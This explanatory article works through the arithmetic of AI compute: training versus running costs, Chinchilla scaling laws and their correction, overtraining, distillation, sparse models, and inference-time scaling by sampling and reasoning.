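# Dividing AI compute between training models and running them, and how much labour results

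## Training compute, running compute and research compute

Companies that develop artificial intelligence own or rent large stocks of specialised computer chips, which they use to produce new AI models and to run existing ones. The work the chips do is called *compute*. A company that uses more compute to produce a model generally gets a more capable one, but has less left to run it, so fewer copies can work at the same time. The way a company divides its compute therefore affects how much work its models can do and how many human workers they might match. Most of the research concerns large language models, which read and write text and computer code. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to estimate how much compute these models need for training and running.

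### Units

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating point operations, each of which is one addition or one multiplication. Some writers use the same abbreviation for operations per second, which measures a chip's speed rather than the total compute a training run uses. *How to Scale Your Model*, an online textbook on the engineering of large models, writes FLOPs/s for the speed to distinguish the two. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. For example, 10²⁵ FLOP is two OOMs more than 10²³.

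A language model handles text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) converted 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.71 words per token.

The model itself is a very long list of learned numbers, its parameters, which sit in large grids. To process a token, the chip turns it into a row of numbers and multiplies that row by one grid after another. In the simplest designs every parameter takes part every time. A mixture-of-experts model works differently: each layer holds many alternative blocks of parameters, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them, typically two. Adding blocks makes the whole model bigger but leaves the work per token about the same. The parameters that do take part are the active parameters, and they set the compute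 cost. (The idle ones still occupy memory, which matters for how many chips a running model needs.)

Chips differ in speed too, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after the NVIDIA chip most widely used for AI in 2023 and 2024. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on coarsely rounded numbers) by the H100's. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch warns that this is an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from the specifications it uses.

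The datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) lists 4,000 trillion operations a second for the H100 at 8 bits and 2,000 trillion at 16 bits, but both figures are for "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips over zeros. Ordinary work runs at half those speeds, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 8 bits and 10¹⁵ at 16 bits.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were in operation, depending on how long installation takes.

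### Why a training token costs three times as much

Write N for the number of active parameters and D for the number of tokens in the training data. Two rules of thumb then cover most of what follows:

- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- running compute ≈ 2 × N for each token

The 2 is there because, when the chip multiplies a row of numbers by a grid, it does one multiplication and one addition for every parameter, adding each product to a running total. A forward pass is one trip through all the grids, and running a finished model involves only forward passes. Each token takes the same amount of computation whether the model is reading it in its instructions or writing it in its answer.

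Training starts with the same forward pass. The model predicts the next token, the software measures the error, and a backward pass calculates how to change each parameter to reduce it. For each grid of parameters, the backward pass needs two multiplications, each as large as the forward one. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the same textbook, derives this with calculus. Suppose the forward step is C = AB, where A holds the inputs and B the parameters, and G is the rate at which the error changes with C. The product AᵀG gives the rate at which the error changes with the parameters, which is used to update them. The product GBᵀ gives the rate at which the error changes with the inputs. Those inputs are the previous layer's output, so the backward pass needs this second product to continue to earlier layers. Each product takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so the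 backward pass takes 4 and the two passes together take 6.

Kaplan and colleagues used the factor of 6 in 2020. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) put the two rules side by side, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, still bases its estimates on the same 2 + 4. The rules are approximations, and their largest omission is attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in its context. By the textbook's count, attention adds a fraction T/8W to training compute, where T is the length of the text in tokens and W is the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside it. At a width of about 8,000, attention adds an eighth for a text of 8,000 tokens, and at 64,000 tokens it takes as much compute as everything else combined. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an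 open model for code, halves the attention term because each token is compared only with earlier ones, which would raise the length at which the two are equal to about 128,000 tokens.

The 2N estimate is close enough for short exchanges, but it is better read as a minimum for an agent that has been working on one task for hours and carries a long record of it. How far the actual compute exceeds that minimum seems to depend on the model's design. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page lists a September 2026 test in which the wait for the first token grew with the square of the context length for two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, but nearly in proportion to it for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

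The conventional estimate of training compute, 6 operations per parameter per token, excludes calculations that are repeated to save memory. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing all of them can take a huge amount of memory. The textbook's example, a 64-layer model that processes 4 million tokens at a time, would need about 84 terabytes. Developers often discard some of these results and recompute them when needed. Recomputing the entire forward pass would raise the total to 8 operations per parameter per token.

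### A model with 100 billion active parameters

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters (N = 10¹¹) on 20 trillion tokens (D = 2 × 10¹³) takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Running the model takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token.

Assuming, for illustration, that an H100 sustains 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, the training run needs about 950 chip-years, so 10,000 H100s would finish it in about five weeks. This is a modest job for a leading company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

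Training the example model took slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI notes that the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute to identify models that pose "systemic risks". The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about forty times as much as the example model. There may well be larger runs, because Epoch has little data on closed models from after early 2025.

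Dividing the first rule by the second shows that the compute used to train a model could instead run it on 6ND / 2N = 3D tokens, or three times its training data, whatever the model's size. For the example model, that is 60 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate, which is now an old figure, 60 trillion tokens would take 600 days.

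The count includes tokens the model reads as well as tokens it writes, so an agent that reads a long file to write a short answer uses most of its allowance on reading. The count is also calculated as if chips generated text as efficiently as they train models, but memory limits usually make generation less efficient.

### Training runs, experiments and customers

The arithmetic so far has covered training and running models, but companies also use compute for research. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes the popular picture as two big buckets, training and inference (running a trained model), and argues that the research side is more complicated than that. The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, comes at the end of a long exploration. Researchers first try out ideas on smaller models, generate artificial training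 data, and carry out "derisking runs", which are rehearsals meant to catch problems before the expensive attempt.

A company's chips therefore divide among:

- final training runs, which produce the models it releases;
- research compute, which covers the experiments and trial runs;
- inference compute, which serves customers and the company's own staff.

The 6ND rule covers only the final training run. An outsider who knows a model's size and the amount of training data can estimate how much compute that run used, but can infer very little from this about how much experimenting came before it. At the three companies for which Epoch made the comparison, final runs used a minority of research and development compute. A published split between "training" and "inference" can easily include experiments in the training share without labelling them.

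Reinforcement learning makes the boundary harder to draw. In this kind of training the model attempts a task many times, such as a programming problem, a checker scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make the better ones more likely. To get the attempts, the developer has to run the model. Every token of an attempt costs 2N to generate, and if the developer trains on it, another 6N. When all the attempts go into training, generation makes up a quarter of the bill. When the developer keeps only one token in ten, each token that survives carries 20N of generation and 6N of training, and more than three quarters of the compute has gone on running a model that no customer has used. (This leaves out the cost of the checker, which may itself be a model.)

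GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* uses the term "inference-during-training" for a closely related practice, in which a developer lets a model use extra compute to do better on a task, then trains models on the results. Generating those results is almost the same work for a chip as answering a customer. It still makes sense to count it as training compute, since its purpose is to produce a model. But the same hardware can switch between the two uses, and a company's own accounts may divide them differently from an outside estimate.

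### Training once and running many times

A developer can train a model once and then copy its parameters for next to nothing, so every copy benefits from the same training. Epoch AI calls this the "train-once-deploy-many" property and argues that it justifies spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person. A surgeon's education, for example, takes decades and serves only one career, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. According to Epoch AI, companies commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, while each running instance needs only a few dozen.

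Training compute per token falls quickly as a model is used more. By these rules, if a model processes Q tokens over its working life, each token takes 2N FLOP to run plus 6ND/Q FLOP as its share of training. For the example model, the two parts are equal after 60 trillion tokens, and the total is 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. After 600 trillion tokens, the total is 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and the training part is a tenth of the running part. Villalobos and Atkinson observe that running a model over its lifetime often takes far more compute than training it.

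Copying a model file takes almost no compute, but running each copy requires chips that cannot train the next model at the same time. Suppose a company has 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP available in a year, roughly what 1,900 H100s would supply at the 40 percent assumed above, and trains on 20 trillion tokens regardless of model size. The compute left after training can process C/(2N) − 3D tokens, where C is the whole compute budget, N is the number of model parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

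| Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Left for running (FLOP) | Tokens the model can process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 0.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 180 trillion |
| 100 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 60 trillion |
| 150 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 × 10²⁵ | 20 trillion |
| 200 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 0 | 0 |

A larger model takes more compute to train and more to process each token. If the company trains a model with 150 billion parameters instead of 100 billion, it can process only a third as many tokens with the compute left over. If experiments also take a quarter of the compute budget, the company can process 30 trillion tokens with the 100-billion-parameter model and none with the 150-billion-parameter model.

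The number of tokens doesn't measure how much work gets done, however, because a more capable model may finish in a thousand tokens what a weaker one fails to do in ten thousand. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and data, give some idea of how much capability extra training adds. With a fixed stock of chips, the company has to decide whether it would get more done with 20 trillion tokens from the best model in the table that it still has enough chips to run, with 180 trillion from the smallest, or with a split somewhere in between.

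## Spending more on training to make each run cheaper

A developer can often reach a given level of capability with a smaller model by training it on more text. Training then takes more compute, but the finished model uses less for each token it processes. Whether this saves compute overall depends on how much extra text the smaller model needs and how heavily people use it. The Chinchilla law, a formula from 2022, is the usual tool for estimating the extra text.

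### The Chinchilla law

During training, a developer tracks the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, so lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, describe how a team at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

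L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. As before, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. (A loss of 1.69 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 18 percent, as a geometric average.) The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grow. For the example model, with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, they come to 0.074 and 0.077, which gives a total loss of 1.84.

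When training compute is fixed at 6ND, a developer can train a larger model only on less text. The loss is lowest where a one percent increase in N would reduce it by as much as a one percent increase in D, which happens when a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ. Researchers call a model at that point *compute-optimal*. Hoffmann's team estimated this point in three ways, two of which gave about 20 training tokens per parameter at the model sizes the team was interested in.

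That was far more text than developers were using. Kaplan and colleagues had advised in 2020 that, with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and the training data only 1.8 times larger. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two per parameter. To test their own advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0 percent, and needed about a quarter of the compute to run. Moving to 20 tokens per parameter therefore improved the model and cut its running compute without using more training compute.

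The third method, which used the fitted formula itself, gave a different optimum from the other two. Its constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original charts, fitted the formula again, and traced the disagreement to two faults. The original paper had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13 percent too large for a typical dataset in the study. The fitting software had also stopped before it reached the best answer, as the original team later confirmed. The new fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, and it implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025)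 tested the original method against a range of disturbances and found its guidance robust. The rule of 20 has held up better than the published constants, but much of the later work on the compute needed to run models relies on the constants.

### Counting the cost of serving

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 gives the lowest loss only for a fixed *training* budget. The rule ignores what happens after training, so a developer that expects heavy use of the model may prefer *overtraining*, which means training a smaller model on more data than would minimise training compute.

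Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the original problem around. Hoffmann's team had fixed the compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana's team, at the software company Databricks, fixed the loss and looked for the N and D that minimise

6ND + 2NQ

where Q is the number of tokens the model will read and write over its lifetime. The equations have no general algebraic solution, so the team solved them numerically, with constants close to the original ones. When Q is much smaller than the training data, the compute-optimal model remains almost the best choice. As Q grows, the best model gets smaller and its training longer.

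They then repeated the calculation in dollars. A chip that is training a model, or reading a prompt, might use 50 percent of its peak speed, but they assumed that one writing text uses only 1 percent, because it produces tokens one after another and spends most of its time waiting for memory. Each written token therefore costs far more than its share of the FLOP, and the case for a small model becomes much stronger:

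| Chinchilla-style model | Tokens served | Equal-loss model with least compute | Compute saved | Equal-loss model with least cost | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, 0.58 trillion tokens | 1 trillion | 8.3 billion, 0.97 trillion | 8.5% | 4.3 billion, 3.1 trillion | 49% |
| 30 billion parameters, 1.56 trillion tokens | 5 trillion | 16.4 billion, 3.3 trillion | 16% | 8.6 billion, 12.1 trillion | 58% |
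| 70 billion parameters, 4.26 trillion tokens | 10 trillion | 41.6 billion, 7.9 trillion | 12% | 21.5 billion, 27 trillion | 54% |

The dollar figures depend on 2023 rental prices and on the 1 percent assumption, which would be too pessimistic for a company that serves many users at once on the same chips. Even so, the gap between the two savings columns suggests that a developer who counts only FLOP would overtrain too little.

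The least-cost models in the table have between about 700 and 1,400 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's team had hardly any data above 100, so small models might stop improving long before 700. To test this, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, without repeating any data. The loss kept falling throughout the range they tested, and scores on a collection of knowledge, reasoning and reading tests improved with it. But they trained only the smallest model on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter. They trained the 2.5-billion-parameter model on at most 500, and the 6-billion-parameter model only once, on 20.

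They also refitted the loss formula, first to their shorter runs only and then with the longer ones added. The fits based on short runs overestimated how much the extra data would help. None of the fits matched the long runs of the 150-million-parameter model well, and the team concluded that the formula may not be flexible enough to cover small and large models together. Overtraining works, but probably less well than the formula predicts, and the error grows the more a developer overtrains.

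Developers have nonetheless trained models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta's LaMA 7B, from 2023, had about 140, and Llama 2 7B had about 290. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, put Llama 3 8B at about 1,875. The ratio of 20 is still common in research, where cheap and comparable runs matter more than serving costs. For instance, the experiments in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) use about 20 tokens per active parameter for models from 80 million to 1 billion parameters. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, found with models of under a billion parameters that the best ratio rises further if users will have a model make many attempts at each task.

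### Halving the example model

By the original formula, a model with 50 billion parameters would need about 1.4 times as much training compute to match the example model's loss. Halving N raises the model term from 0.074 to 0.094, so the data term has to fall from 0.077 to 0.058. That takes about 57 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, which raises training compute from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

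Each token now takes 10¹¹ FLOP to process instead of 2 × 10¹¹. Zhao and Ren give the general break-even rule, in which Q* is the number of served tokens at which the two models have used the same total compute:

Q* = extra training compute / compute saved per token

The break-even point here is about 0.5 × 10²⁵ / 10¹¹, or 50 trillion tokens. At the old figure of 100 billion tokens a day for OpenAI, it would take about 500 days for the smaller model to save as much compute as its extra training used.

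With the corrected constants, the 50-billion-parameter model instead needs about 490 trillion tokens and 12 times the training compute. It breaks even only after some 1,400 trillion served tokens, which would take nearly forty years at the same rate. The results differ so much because the two sets of constants give different compute-optimal amounts of training data. By the original constants as printed, a compute-optimal model of 100 billion parameters needs about 12 trillion tokens, so the example model is only slightly overtrained. By the corrected ones, it needs about 1.8 trillion, and the example model already has eleven times that. The example model has therefore already gained nearly everything it could from more data, and is now limited by its size.

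Neither answer is very reliable. Both apply a formula far outside the range it was fitted to, which was models of up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. In the corrected version, the data term must fall to 0.009. This is a small difference between two estimates, so a slight change in any constant changes the 490 trillion figure a great deal. The example illustrates the method, and it also shows why calculations of this kind that give only one number should be treated with caution.

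The corrected formula gives more believable results for a developer that has not yet overtrained. Suppose it starts from 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the ratio of 20, and considers smaller models with the same loss:

| Active parameters | Training tokens needed | Training compute, relative to the first row | Served tokens to break even with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1 | – |
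| 70 billion | 3.1 trillion | 1.07 | 1.4 trillion |
| 50 billion | 5.2 trillion | 1.3 | 3.7 trillion |
| 30 billion | 20 trillion | 3.0 | 17 trillion |
| 20 billion | 210 trillion | 21 | 150 trillion |

Near the compute-optimal point, making a model slightly smaller barely raises the training compute needed to reach a given loss, but it reduces the compute used for each served token in proportion to the cut. A developer that expects to serve even a few trillion tokens should therefore train a model somewhat below the compute-optimal size. With further cuts, the extra training compute rises steeply. The 30-billion-parameter model uses less total compute than the original after 17 trillion served tokens, but it doesn't use less than the 50-billion-parameter model until about 50 trillion.

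Villalobos and Atkinson used the original formula in 2023 to work out how far this exchange could reasonably go. They counted it as efficient as long as saving the last order of magnitude (OOM) of compute on one side required fewer than six more on the other. Within that range, a developer could cut running compute by a factor of about five (0.7 OOM) by using about sixteen times as much training compute (1.2 OOM more). The last row of the table is similar, with a fivefold cut for 21 times the training compute. The two sets of constants seem to roughly agree when the starting point is compute-optimal.

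### Distillation, pruning and sparse models

Overtraining is the simplest way to make a model cheaper to run, but developers have others. One is distillation, in which they train a small model, the student, to imitate the predictions of a larger one, the teacher. The student can learn more from the teacher's predictions than from ordinary training text, because the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, while the text shows only the token that came next.

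The teacher has to process the text too, which adds compute. If the 100-billion-parameter example model taught a student half its size, each training token would take 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP for the student and another 2 × 10¹¹ for the teacher's forward pass. That is two thirds more than ordinary training, so the student has to learn enough extra from each token to make up for it. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) finds that if a teacher already exists or will serve many students, distillation gives better results than ordinary training up to some level of compute, which rises with the size of the student. If the developer would have to train a teacher for just one student, it does better to train the student directly. Distillation therefore suits companies that want to sell a range of cheaper models beside a large flagship model, because they would build the teacher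 anyway.

Pruning removes the parameters that matter least from a trained model. In the version that Villalobos and Atkinson analysed, the developer trains a model, deletes perhaps the 20 percent of parameters closest to zero, resets the rest to their starting values and trains again. Each round takes less compute than the one before because fewer parameters remain. Reaching a tenth of the original size takes about ten rounds and about 4.5 times the compute of the first run. At the largest scale in the data, this cut running compute by a factor of ten with no loss of performance, a better trade-off than overtraining offers.

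That result comes from image-recognition networks, and language models may have fewer parameters to spare, especially if they are small and already heavily overtrained. Deleting scattered parameters also leaves zeros in their place, which save time only if the chip can skip them. According to NVIDIA's figures, the H100's mode for skipping zeros at most doubles its peak speed, so using this mode alone would not make a model with a tenth of its parameters left run ten times faster on that chip.

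Mixture-of-experts models avoid this problem because they skip parameters in whole blocks. Designers choose this structure before training, so it reduces the compute needed for both training and running the model. In 2022 it was unclear whether the advantage would hold for larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues cited a study in which the gains from adding experts shrank as models grew, but noted that the study had used a fixed amount of training data, which might have hidden some of the benefit.

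Later work suggests the opposite. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds that the advantage of sparse models over dense ones, which use every parameter on every token, grows with the compute budget. Its fitted law predicts that at 10²² FLOP, about a thousandth of the example model's budget, a model with 3.1 percent of its parameters active is more than seven times as efficient as a dense one. The fitted law in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) gives similar results at five compute budgets: as models become sparser, the best total number of parameters rises, while the best number of active parameters and the loss both fall. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), from the Chinese company Tencent and the University of Macau, finds that the best share of active parameters falls as the total number grows.

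Recent open models fit this pattern, though they differ in much besides size:

| Model (2026) | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instella-MoE | 16 billion | 2.8 billion | 17.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |

The figures come from *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By the 2N rule, V4-Pro uses about half as much compute per token as the 100-billion-parameter example model, although it has sixteen times as many parameters in total.

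The model is less convenient to serve, however, partly because its idle parameters still take up memory. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, the routing also makes chips fetch data in irregular patterns, which they handle poorly, and it is hard to stop a few popular experts from becoming bottlenecks. The cost of running the model therefore may not fall in proportion to the number of active parameters.

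Developers combine these methods while also improving their data. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists 8 and 16 billion active parameters for its model. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version performs on a par with V4-Pro, which has 49 billion. If other tests confirm this, the same performance takes between a sixth and a third of the FLOP per token. But the paper attributes part of the improvement to more careful selection of training text, so the saving doesn't show how much sparsity or longer training can achieve alone.

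### Data, model size and demand

All of these savings are limited, most obviously by the supply of text. Sardana's team assumed that the developer has as much data as it wants. The halved example model would need 57 trillion tokens by the more generous estimate, and a developer that runs out of text has to repeat it. Zhao and Ren note that repetition can still improve a model, with diminishing gains. Repetition works less well for sparse models. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* reports that mixtures of experts overfit more to repeated data than dense models do, meaning that they learn the particular text at the expense of general patterns. A developer short of data may therefore have to choose between making its model sparser and training it for longer.

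The loss formula also implies a minimum model size. The term A/Nᵃ remains even with unlimited data, and if it alone exceeds the target loss, no amount of training can reach that target. Under the corrected constants, matching a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens requires at least 15 billion parameters. Matching the example model, which was trained on 20 trillion tokens, requires at least 38 billion, compared with only 12 billion under the original constants.

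De Vries proposed a stricter limit in 2023, suggesting that a model below about 30 percent of the compute-optimal size could never catch up with the compute-optimal model, however long it trained. Sardana and colleagues found no evidence of this, since none of their models stopped improving, but they allow that such a limit might appear beyond 10,000 tokens per parameter. Even if loss keeps falling, further training is of little use if each improvement takes ten times as much text as the last.

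The developer also has to choose a model's size before training, when it can only guess how much people will use the model. Zhao and Ren show why a single forecast can be misleading. If the compute per token is fixed, the expected saving depends only on average demand, but the chance of saving anything depends on how likely demand is to exceed the break-even point. Suppose the halved example model, which breaks even at 50 trillion tokens, has a 90 percent chance of serving 10 trillion tokens and a 10 percent chance of serving 1,000 trillion. Average demand is 109 trillion, so the smaller model saves compute on average, but there is a 90 percent chance that the larger one would have used less.

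Sardana's team also assumed that two models with the same loss attract the same number of requests. They point out that a smaller model may attract more because it answers faster, which would make the break-even date earlier. A competitor's better model could also take away the smaller model's users well before that date, and compute already spent on a long training run can't be recovered.

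## Spending more at run time to get better answers

A finished model can use very different amounts of compute on the same task. It can answer at once, reason for thousands of tokens first, or make a hundred attempts and have software pick the best. More compute often produces a better answer, which researchers call inference scaling or test-time scaling. Inference scaling uses the extra compute again for every task, whereas overtraining a model uses it only once.

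### Reasoning, sampling, search and teams of agents

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it can build on earlier steps and correct them. By the 2N rule, the example model with 100 billion active parameters takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and 6 × 10¹⁵ to write 30,000. The user also waits about thirty times as long, because the model writes the tokens one after another.

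Repeated sampling uses the extra compute to make many separate attempts at the same task. The model chooses tokens with some randomness so that the attempts differ. They can run in parallel, so with enough chips a hundred attempts take little longer than one. A checker then selects one of them. For computer code, the checker can be a set of tests, and for a formal proof, it can be a program that verifies every step. Where neither exists, software can take the most common answer, or a second model can score the attempts.

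Search applies the checker before an attempt is complete. In beam search, the model proposes several next steps, a process reward model scores them, and the software drops the weakest before the model continues. If the scores are right, this saves the compute needed to finish bad attempts. The model can also revise by reading its earlier attempts and writing a new one.

Developers can also put several agents on one task. Often a coordinating agent divides the task among others, which work separately and report back. In a newer arrangement, called a swarm, all the agents read a shared record of what has and hasn't worked. Kilo, which makes software for coding agents, says its swarms of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better on hard problems at a lower total cost, because agents stopped duplicating work and quit once one of them had the answer. This is weak evidence, because Kilo was promoting its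 own swarm tool at the time.

### Why repeated attempts help

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which researchers call *coverage*, is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a p = 2 percent chance of success and the model makes k = 100 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, so coverage is about 87 percent. A perfect checker that lets the model stop at its first success cuts the average number of attempts from 100 to about 43. Including attempts on tasks it never solves, the model makes an average of 1/p = 50 attempts per solved task.

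Real collections of tasks improve more slowly than this because some tasks are much harder than others. The table compares two collections that both have an average p of 2 percent. In the first, every task has p = 2 percent, while the second is made up of four equal groups, with p at 7, 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 percent.

| Attempts per task | Coverage, all tasks equally hard | Coverage, mixed difficulty |
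|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 15% |
| 100 | 87% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 91% |

In the mixed collection, a hundred attempts solve nearly all of the easiest group, so further gains come from the harder groups, each of which needs about ten times as many attempts as the one before. Coverage therefore rises by roughly 25 percentage points with each tenfold increase in attempts. Measurements of inference scaling usually show a steady gain per tenfold increase, and a spread of task difficulties is enough to produce it.

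### The experiments of 2024

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage on five sets of problems. On the four sets covering school mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming, two of Meta's Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at every problem. On the fifth, a set of problems reported in real software called SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each problem.

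DeepSeek's model solved 15.9 percent of the software problems with one attempt, 29.6 percent with five and 56 percent with 250. The best system of the time solved 43 percent with one attempt. If every problem had the same 15.9 percent chance of being solved on each attempt, the formula would give 58 percent for five attempts, so the problems must have differed widely in difficulty. Five attempts still solved more problems for less money than single attempts by GPT-4o, which cost $39 for the whole set and solved 24 percent, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost $51 and solved 26.7 percent. The five attempts cost $10.80.

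Whether many attempts by a small model beat a few by a large one depended on the task. With the same inference compute, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had higher coverage (the share of problems solved by at least one attempt) than the 70-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and formal proofs, but the larger model was almost always better at competitive programming. Brown's team found that the formula c ≈ exp(akᵇ) fits most of their curves, where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are fitted constants, both negative. They describe it as less exact than the scaling laws for training.

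Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, asked when extra inference can replace a larger model. They tested Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 competition mathematics problems, using versions trained to revise answers and to score individual steps. They sorted the problems into five levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts, then chose the best method for each level. Easy problems gained most from repeatedly revising one answer, while hard ones often did best with a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the method by difficulty beat ordinary repeated sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 64 attempts instead of 256. That figure excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, which at 2,048 attempts per problem was far larger than the saving.

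The team then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, giving both the same total compute for training and running. With D training tokens for each model and Q tokens of ordinary use, a model M times smaller can multiply its inference compute by

M + 3(M − 1) × D/Q

because it can use everything it saved on training. For M = 14, the small model could use about 258 times its normal inference compute when Q was 0.16 times D, 63 times when Q was 0.79 times D, and only 16 times when Q was 22 times D. Extra inference generally won on easy problems and when the model had little use. The larger model won on the hardest problems, where extra inference helped very little, and also tended to win when use was heavy.

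OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Two charts showed that its accuracy on AIME, an exam for strong high-school mathematicians, rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning and of the compute used for thinking. OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes. On the 2024 exams, GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems. o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt, 83 percent by majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93 percent when a learned scorer chose from 1,000 answers.

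OpenAI also entered a version with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points under the competition limit of 50 submissions per problem, compared with 156 if its submissions had been chosen at random from its attempts. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. Much of its shortfall under competition rules came from difficulty in selecting its best attempts.

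### How a model learns to use more compute

Earlier models could also write out their reasoning, but they gained much less from doing so at length. Newer models learn to make use of longer reasoning through reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a common version of the method, the software compares the checker's scores for several attempts at the same task and makes the tokens in the better ones more likely, so nobody has to demonstrate good reasoning. If attempts that recheck a doubtful step succeed more often, training makes rechecking more common, and longer chains become useful. OpenAI reports that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when one wasn't working.

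When the checker marks attempts only as right or wrong, GRPO gets no training signal from a task if all the attempts succeed or all fail. If the model succeeds on 2 percent of attempts, a group of two includes both a success and a failure only about 4 percent of the time, compared with about 73 percent for a group of 64. Developers therefore have to generate many attempts to train on hard tasks, which leaves less compute for updating the parameters.

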